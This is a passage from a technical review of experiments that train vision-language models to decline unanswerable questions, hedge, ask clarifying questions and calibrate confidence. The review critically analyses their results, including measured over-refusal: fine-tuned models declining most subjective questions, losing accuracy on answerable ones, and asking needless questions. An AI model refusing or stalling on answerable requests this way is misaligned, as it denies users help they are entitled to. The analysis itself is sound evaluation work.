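| Training data | Qwen-VL-Chat: VQAv2 | Qwen-VL-Chat: UNK-VQA | LLaVA-1.5 7B: VQAv2 | LLaVA-1.5 7B: UNK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
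| Ordinary instructions only | 77.3 | 38.0 | 76.9 | 36.6 |
| Uncertainty dataset only | 69.8 | 60.7 | 50.0 | 47.7 |
| Both | 77.3 | 59.7 | 77.4 | 49.1 |

Training on the uncertainty dataset alone lowered VQAv2 scores, even though half the dataset's questions had answers. Adding ordinary instruction data eliminated the drop and kept nearly all of the improvement on UNK-VQA. LLaVA's fall to 50.0 probably overstates the harm from refusal training, because that version was never trained on ordinary instruction data, whereas Qwen-VL-Chat already had been.

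VQAv2 is not a sensitive test of over-refusal on less common objects, because a model could keep its score by answering questions about dogs and buses while declining to name a sextant it used to recognize.

The researchers also tried R-tuning, which replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" wherever the model had answered wrongly. On the study's own test, it scored 78.3%, against 78.6% for SFT and 69.3% for DPO. These scores don't show that model-specific labels are useless, because the test applies the same labels to every model and so can't measure whether a model declines only the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

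### Whether refusals track ignorance

A model can reduce its errors by declining more questions of every kind, so fewer errors do not prove that it is more likely to decline the questions it would get wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a more direct check for text models. Researchers ask all the questions once, then repeat the declined ones with an instruction to always answer. Suppose a model declines 30 of 100 questions and gets 49 of the other 70 right, or 70%. If it also gets 70% of the declined questions right when forced to answer (21 of 30), its refusals were unrelated to what it knew. If it gets only 3 right, it mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong.

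Wang and colleagues report a similar result for images. They grouped questions by how often the original LLaVA had answered them correctly, and the trained versions declined more often as that rate fell. This also held on A-OKVQA, which was not in the training data. These results are the best evidence in these studies that refusal training can match a model's refusals to the questions it tends to get wrong, although the MMMU results suggest that the match is loose on hard questions.

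Song and colleagues made the 7B model produce "I don't know" for both known and unknown questions and measured the phrase's average log-probability per token. Before training, this corresponded to a probability of about 0.41 on known questions and 0.45 on unknown ones. After ORPO, these rose to 0.47 and 0.53. The gap widened from about 0.03 to 0.06, and the researchers conclude that the model has internalized its knowledge boundary. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such close averages, especially since the refusal also became more probable on known questions and the two groups could still overlap heavily.

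Suresh and colleagues show how much training can raise refusal, but their results don't establish that a model detects anything. They trained three open models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 questions from MoHoBench, the set of visually unanswerable questions described earlier. The table gives the percentage of test questions the models declined when the prompt did not mention declining. SimPO is another preference method that needs no reference model.

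| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 38.9 |

SFT and ORPO raised every model above 80%. DPO added less than 5 points for InternVL3-8B but 54 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that preserved correct answers in LLaVA will preserve them equally well in another model.

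Many of the new refusals also gave an answer, as in "The picture doesn't show this, but it is probably a pantograph." Such mixed replies made up 33.2% of InternVL3-2B's replies after ORPO and 27.9% after SFT. The researchers' main conclusions held when they excluded these replies, but a user would still have to decide whether to believe the refusal or the answer.

The reasons models gave for refusing are not reliable evidence either. Before SFT, about three in five refusals from InternVL3-2B cited a lack of visual evidence. After SFT, all 789 refusals did, including those that came with an answer. The model may have learned the explanation together with the refusal.

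About a third of the test questions ask for subjective or philosophical judgements. The SFT version of InternVL3-2B must have declined at least 64% of these to reach its total number of refusals, even if it declined all the remaining questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the minimum is 85%. A user who asks what mood a photograph conveys would usually get a refusal instead of an opinion.

### Instructions, steering and an easy control

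Prompts also changed refusal rates when the evidence in the pictures stayed the same. Suresh and colleagues gave untrained models an instruction to decline if the image lacked evidence. Placing the instruction before the question raised refusals by 27 to 39 percentage points. Moving it after the question lowered the rate by about 8 points in both InternVL models but raised the rate by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

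They also tried steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs and leaves its parameters alone. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the untrained model had declined, subtracted the average for questions it had answered, and called the result v. They then replaced each relevant hidden state h with

h + α · v / |v|

where α sets the strength. Across three models and seven prompt conditions, this raised refusals by 1 to 15 points. A random direction and one built from shuffled labels had no clear positive effect. So v does influence refusal, but it may represent a general tendency to decline and carry no information about the evidence in a picture.

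Research on text models makes this possibility more plausible. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with safety refusals on 213 sets of closely matched prompts. The two types shared an internal component, and each also had components of its own. Steering or training that strengthens the shared component could increase both kinds of refusal.

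To check that their models had not started declining everything, Suresh and colleagues asked each trained version to explain what was in 176 pictures. None declined any of these requests, and with steering, none declined any of 704 similar requests.

This control is too easy to rule out over-refusal. Any correct detail counts as a helpful reply, so a model can pass by describing a planimeter as "a metal instrument on a table" without knowing what it is. A model that had learned to decline every specific question would still pass if it answered open-ended requests for descriptions. The researchers also measured accuracy on MMMU, where no training method caused a clear change. The trained models are therefore unlikely to decline everything, but MMMU consists mostly of multiple-choice exam questions, which look very different from the questions in MoHoBench. The researchers acknowledge that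 they had no answerable questions matched to the unanswerable ones.

### Questions with an answerable part

*Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) provides this kind of match. Its benchmark, KoNA, has three questions for each of 3,100 pictures. The first gives the model a reason to decline or correct the user. The second combines that problem with something the model can answer. The third is structured similarly, but the model can answer every part.

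One picture shows a spice jar with an unreadable label. The combined question asks for the jar's shape and brand, so a good reply describes the shape and says the brand isn't legible. The fully answerable version could ask for the shape and colour instead.

KoNA covers false premises, details hidden from view, facts that no picture could settle, physical tasks that a model cannot perform, and harmful requests. It therefore mixes safety refusals with other kinds of refusal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions, and human workers checked the 1,500 test sets.

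Untrained models often failed even on the simple version. GPT-5 handled 55% of the single problems correctly and 42% of the combined questions, which required getting both parts right. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 59% to 34%, and InternVL3-2B from 25% to 10%.

The researchers trained two small models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,200 examples: 1,000 combined questions, 100 single problems and 100 fully answerable questions. They then trained the models on another 100 examples with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same question. A reply scored 1 point if it handled the problem correctly, 0.7 if it did so but got a fact wrong about the answerable part, and 0 if it mishandled the problem.

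The table gives the percentage of correct replies from InternVL3-2B at different stages. The first two columns are averages over the five kinds of problem.

| Training | Single problem | Combined question | Fully answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 | 77 |
| SFT without answerable examples | 88 | 89 | 38 |
| SFT with answerable examples | 88 | 88 | 60 |
| SFT with answerable examples, then GRPO | 92 | 90 | 70 |

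The second row shows why tests need fully answerable questions. This version's accuracy on answerable questions has halved, even though its first two scores are excellent. The combined questions did not reveal the drop because each contained a problem as well as an answerable part, so a model that always refused or corrected something could still do well.

Adding a hundred answerable examples recovered 22 of the 39 points InternVL3-2B had lost without them, and GRPO recovered another 10. Qwen2.5-VL-3B followed the same pattern, scoring 73% untrained, 53% after training without answerable examples, and 71% after the full training. Kim and colleagues say performance on answerable questions was largely maintained, which is fair for Qwen, which lost 2 points, but less so for InternVL3-2B, which lost 7.

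The gains on problem questions may be somewhat inflated, because the training and test questions came from the same procedure and GPT-5-mini judged replies in both training and testing. It agreed with human judges on about 95% of decisions, so random errors are a minor concern, but the models could still have learned to fit its systematic biases. The trained models usually improved by less on questions adapted from other benchmarks. For instance, InternVL3-2B rose from 37% to 57% on single questions from MM-UPD, and from 16% to 60% on combined ones.

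Larger models improved a lot with instructions alone. When the prompt explained when to correct, express uncertainty or decline, Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 87% on single problems and 79% on combined questions. The researchers measured accuracy on fully answerable questions only when the prompt lacked these instructions, so it isn't clear how many good answers were lost by adding them.

KoNA does not test unfamiliar objects. As in most of the benchmarks above, the problems in its questions are the same for every model. A version for unfamiliar objects would need separate labels for each model, like those in Visual-Idk. It could then include a question about a planimeter, such as "How many arms does this instrument have, and what is it called?" A model unfamiliar with planimeters should answer "two" and decline only to name the instrument.

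Even the fully trained KoNA models sometimes left out useful information. In the spice jar example, one correctly reported that the brand was unreadable but did not describe the jar's shape. Another correctly said it could not shave a barber's client, but also declined to explain how to shave, which it could have done in words. A similar reply to the planimeter photograph would omit the hinged arms and the graduated wheel, details a user could have typed into a search engine.

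## Training experiments on hedging and clarifying questions

Besides training vision-language models to decline, researchers have trained them to ask what a question means, list several answers, state how confident they are, or choose how specific a name to give.

### Asking what the user means

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, built ClearVQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions about pictures. It covers three kinds of ambiguity:

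| Problem | User's question | What the model should check | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear object | "What is the item used for?" | Whether the user means the item a man is resting on | Carrying luggage |
| Unclear intent | "Where is she sitting outdoors?" | Whether the user wants the name of the city | Paris |
| Misspelling | "What type of invent might this be?" | Whether "invent" should be "event" | Dental convention |

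Ambiguous questions from real users are hard to mark because nobody recorded what the user meant. Jian and colleagues therefore started with clear questions that already had answers. GPT-4 made a detail vague or misspelled a word in each one, then wrote a clarifying question that would recover the original meaning. This gave 17,334 training questions and 4,025 test questions. Twelve volunteers screened the test questions and accepted 76% to 82% of each kind.

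The researchers first used SFT to train LLaVA-1.5 on short conversations. After an ambiguous question, the model asked a clarifying question, the user replied "yes", and the model answered. In some conversations, the user first replied "no" and the model tried another interpretation. After a clear question, the model answered immediately. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer a clarifying question over a direct answer when the user's question was ambiguous, and a direct answer when it was clear.

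In the tests, GPT-4 played the user and could reply only "yes" or "no". If the model had not found the right meaning after three attempts, it had to answer without that conversation. The table shows accuracy on the ambiguous questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3 | 31.9 |
| Trained, but answering directly | 30.9 | 31.6 |
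| Trained, with a caption in place of the clarifying exchange | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| Trained and free to ask | 35.0 | 37.9 |

Most of the improvement came from finding out what the user meant, since additional training and a description of the picture helped much less.

Teaching a model to ask clarifying questions could make it ask too often, much as SFT on refusals led to over-refusal. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) criticises ClearVQA for training a model to always ask, but this is true only of ambiguous questions, because the training data also includes clear ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the 13B model asked for clarification on about 54% of the ambiguous questions and, judging by its precision, only about 3.5% of the clear ones. GPT-4o, prompted to ask if a question was ambiguous, did so on about 44% and 19%. The trained model's main fault in this test was therefore asking too rarely.

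The test may have been easier than real use, because GPT-4 had rewritten the ambiguous questions but not the clear ones, and the model could have told them apart by style. However, Jian and colleagues also tested the 13B model on 400 ambiguous questions written by people. It asked for clarification on 41% of them, and its accuracy was 39.7, compared with 35.3 when it answered directly.

### Choosing between answering, listing and asking

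Asking isn't always the best response to an ambiguous question. If a picture shows two apples and the user asks what colour "this apple" is, it's quicker to give both colours. Jang and Kim built AQuA to train models to choose between four responses:

| Type | What the picture shows | Example question | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Any scene | "What food is on the baking tray?" | Answer |
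| Inferable | One prominent object | "What toppings are on this?" | State what "this" means, then answer |
| Few options | Two or three prominent objects | "What is this player doing right now?" | Answer for each |
| Many options | Five or more prominent objects | "What shape is this furniture?" | Ask which one |

The pictures come from COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around each object. The researchers used the boxes to calculate how prominent each object was:

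prominence = 0.7 × relative size + 0.3 × closeness to the centre

An object counted as prominent if it scored above 0.6. For example, one with a relative size of 0.8 and a closeness of 0.5 would score 0.71. GPT-5 wrote a question and answer for each picture, and GPT-5-mini removed unsuitable ones. This produced 3,600 training items and 3,600 test items, with 900 of each type in each set. Two crowd workers had to approve each test item.

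Jang and Kim trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B with SFT, then with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning used on KoNA. The GRPO stage used only 60 questions. The model wrote four replies to each question, and GPT-5-mini scored them. A reply received 1 point for the right response without factual errors, 0.7 for the right response with a factual error, and 0 for any other response.

GRPO compares each reply with the others in its group:

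advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a user asks about "this vehicle" in an image of a busy street. Of four replies, one is a question about which vehicle the user means (1 point), one is the same question but mentions a truck that isn't there (0.7), and two describe the nearest car (0 each). The average is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.44, so the advantages are about 1.3, 0.6, −1.0 and −1.0. Training makes both questions more likely, including the one that mentions the nonexistent truck, and both direct answers less likely.

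The table gives the percentage of test items on which each model chose the right response. "Told" means the prompt described the four strategies.

| Model | Clear | Inferable | Few options | Many options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5, told | 94.6 | 59.0 | 10.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told | 99.1 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told | 99.8 | 5.9 | 17.1 | 46.1 |
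| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 97.1 | 0.1 | 33.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after SFT | 99.6 | 92.2 | 61.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after SFT and GRPO | 99.6 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 86.3 |

When the right response was to ask a clarifying question, GPT-5 did so 0.8% of the time, or 4.8% when it was told the strategies. The trained 3B model did so 86.3% of the time.

The "inferable" scores understate the untrained models' ability. A correct response has to state what "this" refers to, so a model that replied only "mustard and ketchup" would apparently be marked wrong even if it had interpreted the question correctly.

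The trained model's 99.6% on clear questions is also a poor measure of over-asking, because those questions never contain vague words such as "this" or "these". All the other questions do, so a model could recognize the clear ones without looking at the picture. The inferable questions are a better test because they contain vague words but don't require clarification. After GRPO, the model handled 23% of them wrongly, sometimes by listing options or asking needless questions.

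GRPO improved some responses at the expense of others. Compared with SFT alone, Qwen's score rose by 21 points on questions with few options but fell by 15 on inferable ones. InternVL3-2B gained 22 points on the first type and lost about 3 on the second. When the researchers doubled the number of GRPO questions to 120, Qwen's score on inferable questions recovered to 86.4%, but its score on those with few options fell to 73.3%. A few dozen examples can therefore noticeably change which type of response the model tends to give.

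The strategies carried over to photographs from another collection, Open Images. The trained Qwen model chose the right response for 97% of clear questions, 87% of inferable ones, 76% of those with few options and 89% of those with many. The researchers generated these questions the same way as before, so the test doesn't show whether the strategies also carry over to questions from real users.

They also tested whether the models could use a clarification. For 100 questions with many options, GPT-5 wrote a hint, such as which player the user meant. With the hints, Qwen answered 80% of the questions correctly and InternVL3-2B answered 73%. The researchers don't report the models' accuracy on these questions without the hints, so the benefit of asking is unclear.

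People often disagreed with AQuA's labels. For each of 200 items, three annotators chose whether to answer, list the options or ask. Their majority choice matched the label for 98 of the 100 clear and inferable items, but for only 32 of the 50 items with few options and 32 of the 50 with many. The trained Qwen model matched the labels more often than people did in both of these last two groups, so part of its score reflects the dataset's convention about when to list and when to ask.

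### Asking only when a question is ambiguous

Over-asking is a problem when a method encourages questions regardless of the input. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of about 8 billion parameters in *AmbiSteer*, without retraining them. They tried to make the models ask questions on ClearVQA and list options on AQuA. They combined a prompt with steering, the method Suresh and colleagues used to raise refusals. They derived the steering direction from the average difference in hidden states between replies that recognized the ambiguity and replies that committed to one interpretation.

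On ClearVQA, Qwen3-VL-8B produced clarifying questions for 3% of the ambiguous items with steering alone, 44% with prompting alone, and 92% with both. Across all the models and both datasets, combining the two methods produced a clarifying question or a list of options for an average of 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of clear ones.

The researchers then trained a small classifier on Qwen3-VL's hidden states to predict whether a question was ambiguous. If it predicted that a question was clear, the system reversed the steering direction. This reduced needless asking and listing from 66.3% to 17.0%, but it also reduced asking and listing on ambiguous questions from 86.4% to 73.6%. The classifier correctly classified 93.8% of AQuA test items but only 77.2% of ClearVQA items, and its mistakes accounted for most of the remaining errors on ClearVQA. Riedler and colleagues found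 that some of the ClearVQA questions labelled ambiguous were actually clear. They relabelled the data, but bad labels may still explain some of the classifier's apparent errors.

A reply can be the right type and still contain factual errors. A human annotator checked each model's replies to 50 ambiguous AQuA questions. Depending on the model, 26 to 31 replies listed the options and described them accurately, while another 9 to 16 listed options but got facts wrong.

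### Whether questions follow the model's uncertainty

A model might ask in situations that a dataset labels as ambiguous but fail to ask when it is unsure itself. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask when they are unsure. They prompted the models but did not train them. They used recorded games in which a person described one of three grids of coloured squares, as in "Bottom left is bright pink". The model had to pick the right grid.

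The researchers ran each model five times per description. They took its most common choice as its answer and the share of runs that gave that answer as its confidence. They then told each model to ask a clarifying question if it was uncertain. A model whose questions matched its uncertainty would ask mostly about descriptions on which it had been less confident and less accurate.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
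|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items without asking | 91% | 77% |
| Share of items on which it asked | 13% | 24% |
| Earlier accuracy on the items it asked about | 71% | 78% |
| Earlier confidence on all items | 99% | 91% |
| Earlier confidence on the items it asked about | 96% | 87% |

GPT-5-mini mostly behaved as intended. It asked clarifying questions on 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the harder ones, and it had been much less accurate on the items it asked about. Its confidence on those items was still 96%, which barely reflected the lower accuracy.

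In the sample shown in the table, Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked clarifying questions about as often on easy items as on hard ones. On the full dataset, the items it asked about were somewhat harder for it. Its earlier accuracy on those items was 63%, compared with 71% overall. The 7B version almost never asked.

One of the researchers then replied to all 116 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had asked in the sample. Only 42% of these questions were relevant to the task, and in many the model just asked which grid the person meant. After the replies, the model's accuracy on these items went from 77.6% to 74.1%, a difference of about four items. Asking therefore took up the user's time without improving the answers. In ClearVQA, by contrast, training had taught the model to propose a specific meaning for the user to confirm.

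### Training a model to state its confidence

When a language model has not been trained to hedge reliably, its hedges are a weak guide to whether its answers are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The presence and strength of a hedge separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

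Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating an accurate confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a reward from earlier work that adds a penalty for miscalibration to the usual point for a right answer:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A wrong answer therefore scores −1 at 100% confidence and 0 at 0% confidence.

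If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives 2p(1 − c) = 2(1 − p)c, so c = p. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model states its true chance of being right. For p = 0.6, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. At c = p, the expected reward is p², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises the reward.

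Even well-calibrated numbers may not show a user which answers to trust, as in the earlier example of a model that was 95% confident about every photograph. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports a related weakness in vision-language models. A model's stated confidence changed little when researchers replaced or removed parts of its reasoning, or when its own reasoning included doubts. Some training for calibration made this worse.

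Rewards can also encourage a model to hedge everything. To prevent this when training image captioning, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) allows one hedge per 90 words without penalty and multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, for each additional hedge. Five excess hedges reduce the reward by about 39%. The penalty counts phrases from a fixed list without checking whether the doubt is justified, so an excess hedge about an unfamiliar object, such as a planimeter, reduces the reward by the same amount as one about a familiar object, such as a teapot.

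### Training a model to choose how specific to be

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models on naming organisms at different levels. Average accuracy was 12.3% for the scientific name, 24.7% for the genus, 38.2% for the family and 72.5% for the phylum, a very broad group. The models would be right about three times as often if they named the family instead of the species. Answering "Chordata" every time would score 50% at the phylum level, which makes the 72.5% less impressive.

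Training on these hierarchies doesn't necessarily teach a model when to give a broader category instead of a specific one. In both *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) and *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026), the question specifies the level, so the model doesn't have to choose one.

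Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, let the model choose. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 3,000 photographs of birds. The model named each bird ten times, and another language model compared the replies with the correct label. A reply earned 1 point if it was at least as informative as the best of the ten, and 0 otherwise. For a photograph of a golden-winged warbler, the reward works like this:

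| Best of the ten replies | Replies that earn 1 | Replies that earn 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Golden-winged warbler" | The exact name | "Warbler", "bird", refusals and wrong names |
| "Warbler" | "Warbler" | "Bird", refusals and wrong names |
| "Bird" | "Bird" | Refusals and wrong names |
| A refusal | Refusals | Wrong names |
| A wrong name | None | All ten |

The standard therefore depends on what the model can name, a little like the labels in Visual-Idk. If the model's best answer is "warbler", training does not push it to guess the species. But one lucky guess raises the standard. If one of ten replies gives the exact species, four say "warbler" and five name the wrong species, the four correct but broader replies earn the same reward as the five wrong ones. Visual-Idk, by contrast, counted a question as known only if at least seven of ten answers were right.

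The researchers tested the model on subjects other than birds. The table gives the percentage of replies of each kind, leaving out refusals. "Exact" includes the few names that were narrower than the label.

| Test subject and training | Exact | Slightly broader | Much broader | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowers, food and pets** | | | | |
| None | 39.5 | 4.3 | 39.4 | 15.4 |
| SFT | 66.8 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 19.3 |
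| GRPO, rewarding only exact names | 56.8 | 5.0 | 16.2 | 21.5 |
| GRPO, rewarding the best of ten | 69.0 | 5.1 | 10.7 | 15.2 |
| **Cars and aircraft** | | | | |
| None | 4.0 | 12.8 | 74.5 | 8.1 |
| SFT | 23.0 | 50.8 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| GRPO, rewarding only exact names | 25.9 | 53.9 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| GRPO, rewarding the best of ten | 26.2 | 54.2 | 5.1 | 14.5 |

The adjusted reward greatly increased the number of exact names for flowers, food and pets without increasing errors. Names for cars and aircraft also became much more specific, but the error rate rose from 8.1% to 14.5%.

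Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong name is. Suppose an exact name earns 1 point, a slightly broader one 0.75 and a much broader one 0.5, as in another reward that Angheben and colleagues tried. Before any deduction for errors, training raises the score on cars and aircraft from about 51 to 69 points per 100 photographs. Deducting about 2.9 points for each of the 6.4 additional errors would cancel this gain. A user who would deduct more than that for a wrong name would be better off with the untrained model.

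The trained model never declined to answer in these tests. Under the adjusted reward, a refusal earns a point only if none of the ten replies is better, which will be rare because "bird" is a correct reply to every training photograph. The researchers also tried a fixed reward of 0.25 for refusals alongside the partial credit above, but that model never declined either. A correct but much broader name earned 0.5, so giving one had a higher expected reward than refusing whenever it had more than a 50% chance of being right.

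### Unclear questions and unfamiliar objects

ClearVQA and AQuA vary how ambiguous the question is, mostly using pictures of everyday things. AQuA's filter keeps only questions about visible properties, such as colour, shape and number. A model could answer those questions about a planimeter without recognising it. A model trained on this data can therefore learn to ask which object the user means without learning to ask what an unfamiliar object is.

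Training on AQuA could even discourage a model from asking the user for an explanation. Suppose a user shows the model a single planimeter on a table and asks, "What is this?" The question uses a vague word and the picture has one prominent object, which matches AQuA's inferable type. AQuA teaches the model to say that "this" means the metal instrument and then commit to an answer. Jang and Kim did not test whether their models respond this way to unfamiliar objects.

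ClearVQA has a different limitation. Its simulated user can only confirm or reject an interpretation that the model proposes. If the model asks whether the instrument is a pantograph, the user can say "no" but can't say that it is a planimeter.

No known published experiment trains a vision-language model to choose between a plain answer, a hedge and a request for an explanation according to how familiar the object is. Song et al. and Wang et al. based their labels on what each model knew, but trained it only to answer or decline. Angheben et al. come closest to training graded responses in this way, but their reward encourages more specific names and never questions. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose between asking and answering, but for questions that lack context.

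A suitable dataset would vary the ambiguity of the question and the familiarity of the object separately, with familiarity measured for each model. If the user asks "What is this?", the best replies might be:

| | One object | Several similar objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the model** | "A hammer." | "Which tool do you mean?" |
| **Unfamiliar to the model** | "I don't recognise this instrument. What is it?" | "Which instrument do you mean?" |

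A model that had learned only to detect ambiguity would do well on three of the four cells but fail on the single unfamiliar object, which it would confidently name.

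## Systems in which a separate detector chooses the response

Mouchon's system answers plainly, hedges or asks for an explanation, although nobody trained its vision-language model to choose among these responses. A separate detector scores how new the input is, and the system turns the score into an instruction in the model's prompt. A detector that acts before the model replies is called a gate.

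### How a score becomes a response

The detector uses SigLIP, an encoder that gives similar embeddings to a picture and its matching text. The encoder is frozen, meaning it receives no further training. The system measures the cosine similarity between each new input and the concepts users have taught it, and keeps the highest value.

Subtracting that similarity from 1 would be a poor measure of novelty, because unrelated pairs already score about 0.72. Without rescaling, one new image had a novelty of only 0.39, which put it in the hedging range, and the model began to make things up. Mouchon therefore measures how far the best match lies above the usual similarity of unrelated concepts, using a z-score (a distance from the average in standard deviations). A simplified formula shows the effect:

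novelty = 1 − (similarity − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72)

A best match of 0.72 gives a novelty of 1.0, and one of 0.96 gives about 0.14. These are close to the values that Mouchon's own rescaling gives for new and taught concepts. Two cut-offs then determine the instruction:

| Novelty | Instruction to the model | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | The concept is known, so answer from the stored fact | Plain answer |
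| 0.35 to 0.65 | Suggest an identification but say that it is uncertain | Hedge |
| Above 0.65 | Describe only what is visible, say that the concept is new and ask the user to explain it | Request for explanation |

The vision-language model, either Qwen2.5-VL 7B or Gemma 4 12B, still writes the reply. A model that follows instructions badly could therefore name the object anyway.

### Teaching the system about a planimeter

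Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a planimeter, and the best match in memory is a sextant with a similarity of 0.74. The simplified formula gives a novelty of about 0.93. The model describes the hinged arms and the graduated wheel, says the instrument is new to it and asks what it is. The user explains that it is a polar planimeter, which measures areas. The system then sends the model a short additional request to check whether the user's message contains a fact worth remembering. If it does, the system saves the explanation with the picture's embedding.

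When the user later uploads a similar photograph, the similarity might be 0.96 and the novelty 0.14. The system retrieves the explanation and adds it to the prompt, and the model answers, "This is a polar planimeter." A photograph from an unusual angle might match at only 0.86, which gives a novelty of 0.50, so the system hedges.

Mouchon also added a rule to the prompt that the stored explanation overrides the model's own beliefs, because the model would otherwise go by the appearance of an abstract image it had been taught and contradict the user. The rule lets users correct the model's mistakes but also introduce new ones. If the user had called the planimeter a pantograph, the system would have stored that and repeated it. Mouchon did not test false explanations.

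The system has separate stores for the current conversation, recently taught concepts, and long-term concepts. A consolidation step, which Mouchon calls sleep, runs on command or when the recent store is full. It merges recent entries into the long-term store and empties the recent one. The vision-language model's parameters never change, so removing the memory would erase everything users had taught the system.

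For typed questions, a text encoder called BGE-M3 searches for a matching stored fact. Mouchon made the matching conservative, so the encoder can miss a fact that is worded very differently from the question. When that happens, the model answers from general knowledge.

### What the tests measured

| Test | Full system | Vision-language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Separating taught from untaught concepts (AUROC) | 0.966 | 0.618 for stated confidence, 0.292 for token probability |
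| Recalling 50 taught facts after consolidation | 99.2% | 0% |
| Using corrected facts | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Recognizing a specific named object after one example | 100% | 0% |
| Telling that object from a look-alike | 100% | 0% |
| Declining to name an unknown object | 100% | 100% |

The AUROC of 0.966 comes from BGE-M3's text score, not from SigLIP's comparison of pictures. Mouchon drew the concepts from a pool of people, places, technical items and invented terms. The result therefore doesn't show how well the system detects unfamiliar objects in photographs.

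The comparison with the model's own confidence is also uneven. A concept counted as "known" if Mouchon had taught it to the memory that the detector searches, but the model's confidence concerns what it learned in training. If an untaught concept was a real city, the model could correctly classify it as known, and the test would count that as an error.

Mouchon attributes the low score for token probability to the model's claims of knowledge being as confident for invented concepts as for real ones, but equal confidence would give an AUROC of about 0.5, not 0.292. Reversing the signal would give 0.708, higher than the 0.618 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was also unstable, falling to 0.51 when the model sampled its replies at random.

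The recall test shows that the memory works as storage. Mouchon taught the system fifty facts, ran the consolidation step, cleared the conversation and asked about each fact, repeating this five times. The model alone had neither the memory nor the conversation, so it could not have recalled anything. A comparison with a system that searched the saved explanations directly would show whether consolidation adds anything.

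In the correction test, the full system's advantage came from one fact, the height of Mont Blanc. Users taught the model that the summit is 4,806 metres high, but on its own it kept giving the figure from its training. An earlier version of the memory fixed this with Gemma but not with Qwen. Every version passed other tests of fact retention, reworded questions and conversational memory, because the facts were still in the conversation.

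The detector made no difference on the test closest to the planimeter case, which measured whether the model declined to name an unknown object. Mouchon explains that the unmodified model was already honest when asked for a specific name it could not know. But a planimeter has a common name that the model might have learned, and the WorldVQA results suggest that models usually guess in such cases.

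Mouchon did not evaluate the hedging range. A test would need pictures that score between 0.35 and 0.65, such as taught objects seen from new angles, and a count of how often the hedged names were right.

The best evidence on pictures comes from Mouchon's other system, an image classifier without a language model. Its detector is a small network that predicts an image's full embedding from a partly masked view, and a large prediction error indicates a new category. The detector separated new categories from known ones with an AUROC between 0.93 and 1.0. It works differently from the detector attached to the vision-language model, so its results can't replace the missing test of that detector.

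The classifier also gives better evidence for consolidation. It learned 1,000 categories in 50 batches, and Mouchon then tested it on the five oldest. Rehearsing old and new examples together raised accuracy on those five from 65.8% to 83.5% with one encoder and from 25.9% to 77.2% with another. Rehearsing only the five most recent batches gave lower accuracy than no rehearsal. Each result comes from a single run.

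Mouchon is the only author and describes both systems as proofs of concept.

### Objects that nobody has taught the system

Almost any vision-language model can recognize a hammer. But if nobody has taught the system about hammers, its memory contains no close match, and the detector may treat the hammer as new. The system would then ask the user what it is. Mouchon did not measure how often this happens with everyday objects.

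The loss could be large. The earlier example had 100 photographs, 60 of objects the model can name and 40 of objects it can't. With the illustrative payoffs from the theory section, asking about all 100 earns 30 points, while naming the 60 and asking about the 40 earns 72. A developer could reduce the problem by filling the memory beforehand with objects that the particular model names reliably, but identifying them would require the kind of repeated testing that Song and colleagues used to label Visual-Idk.

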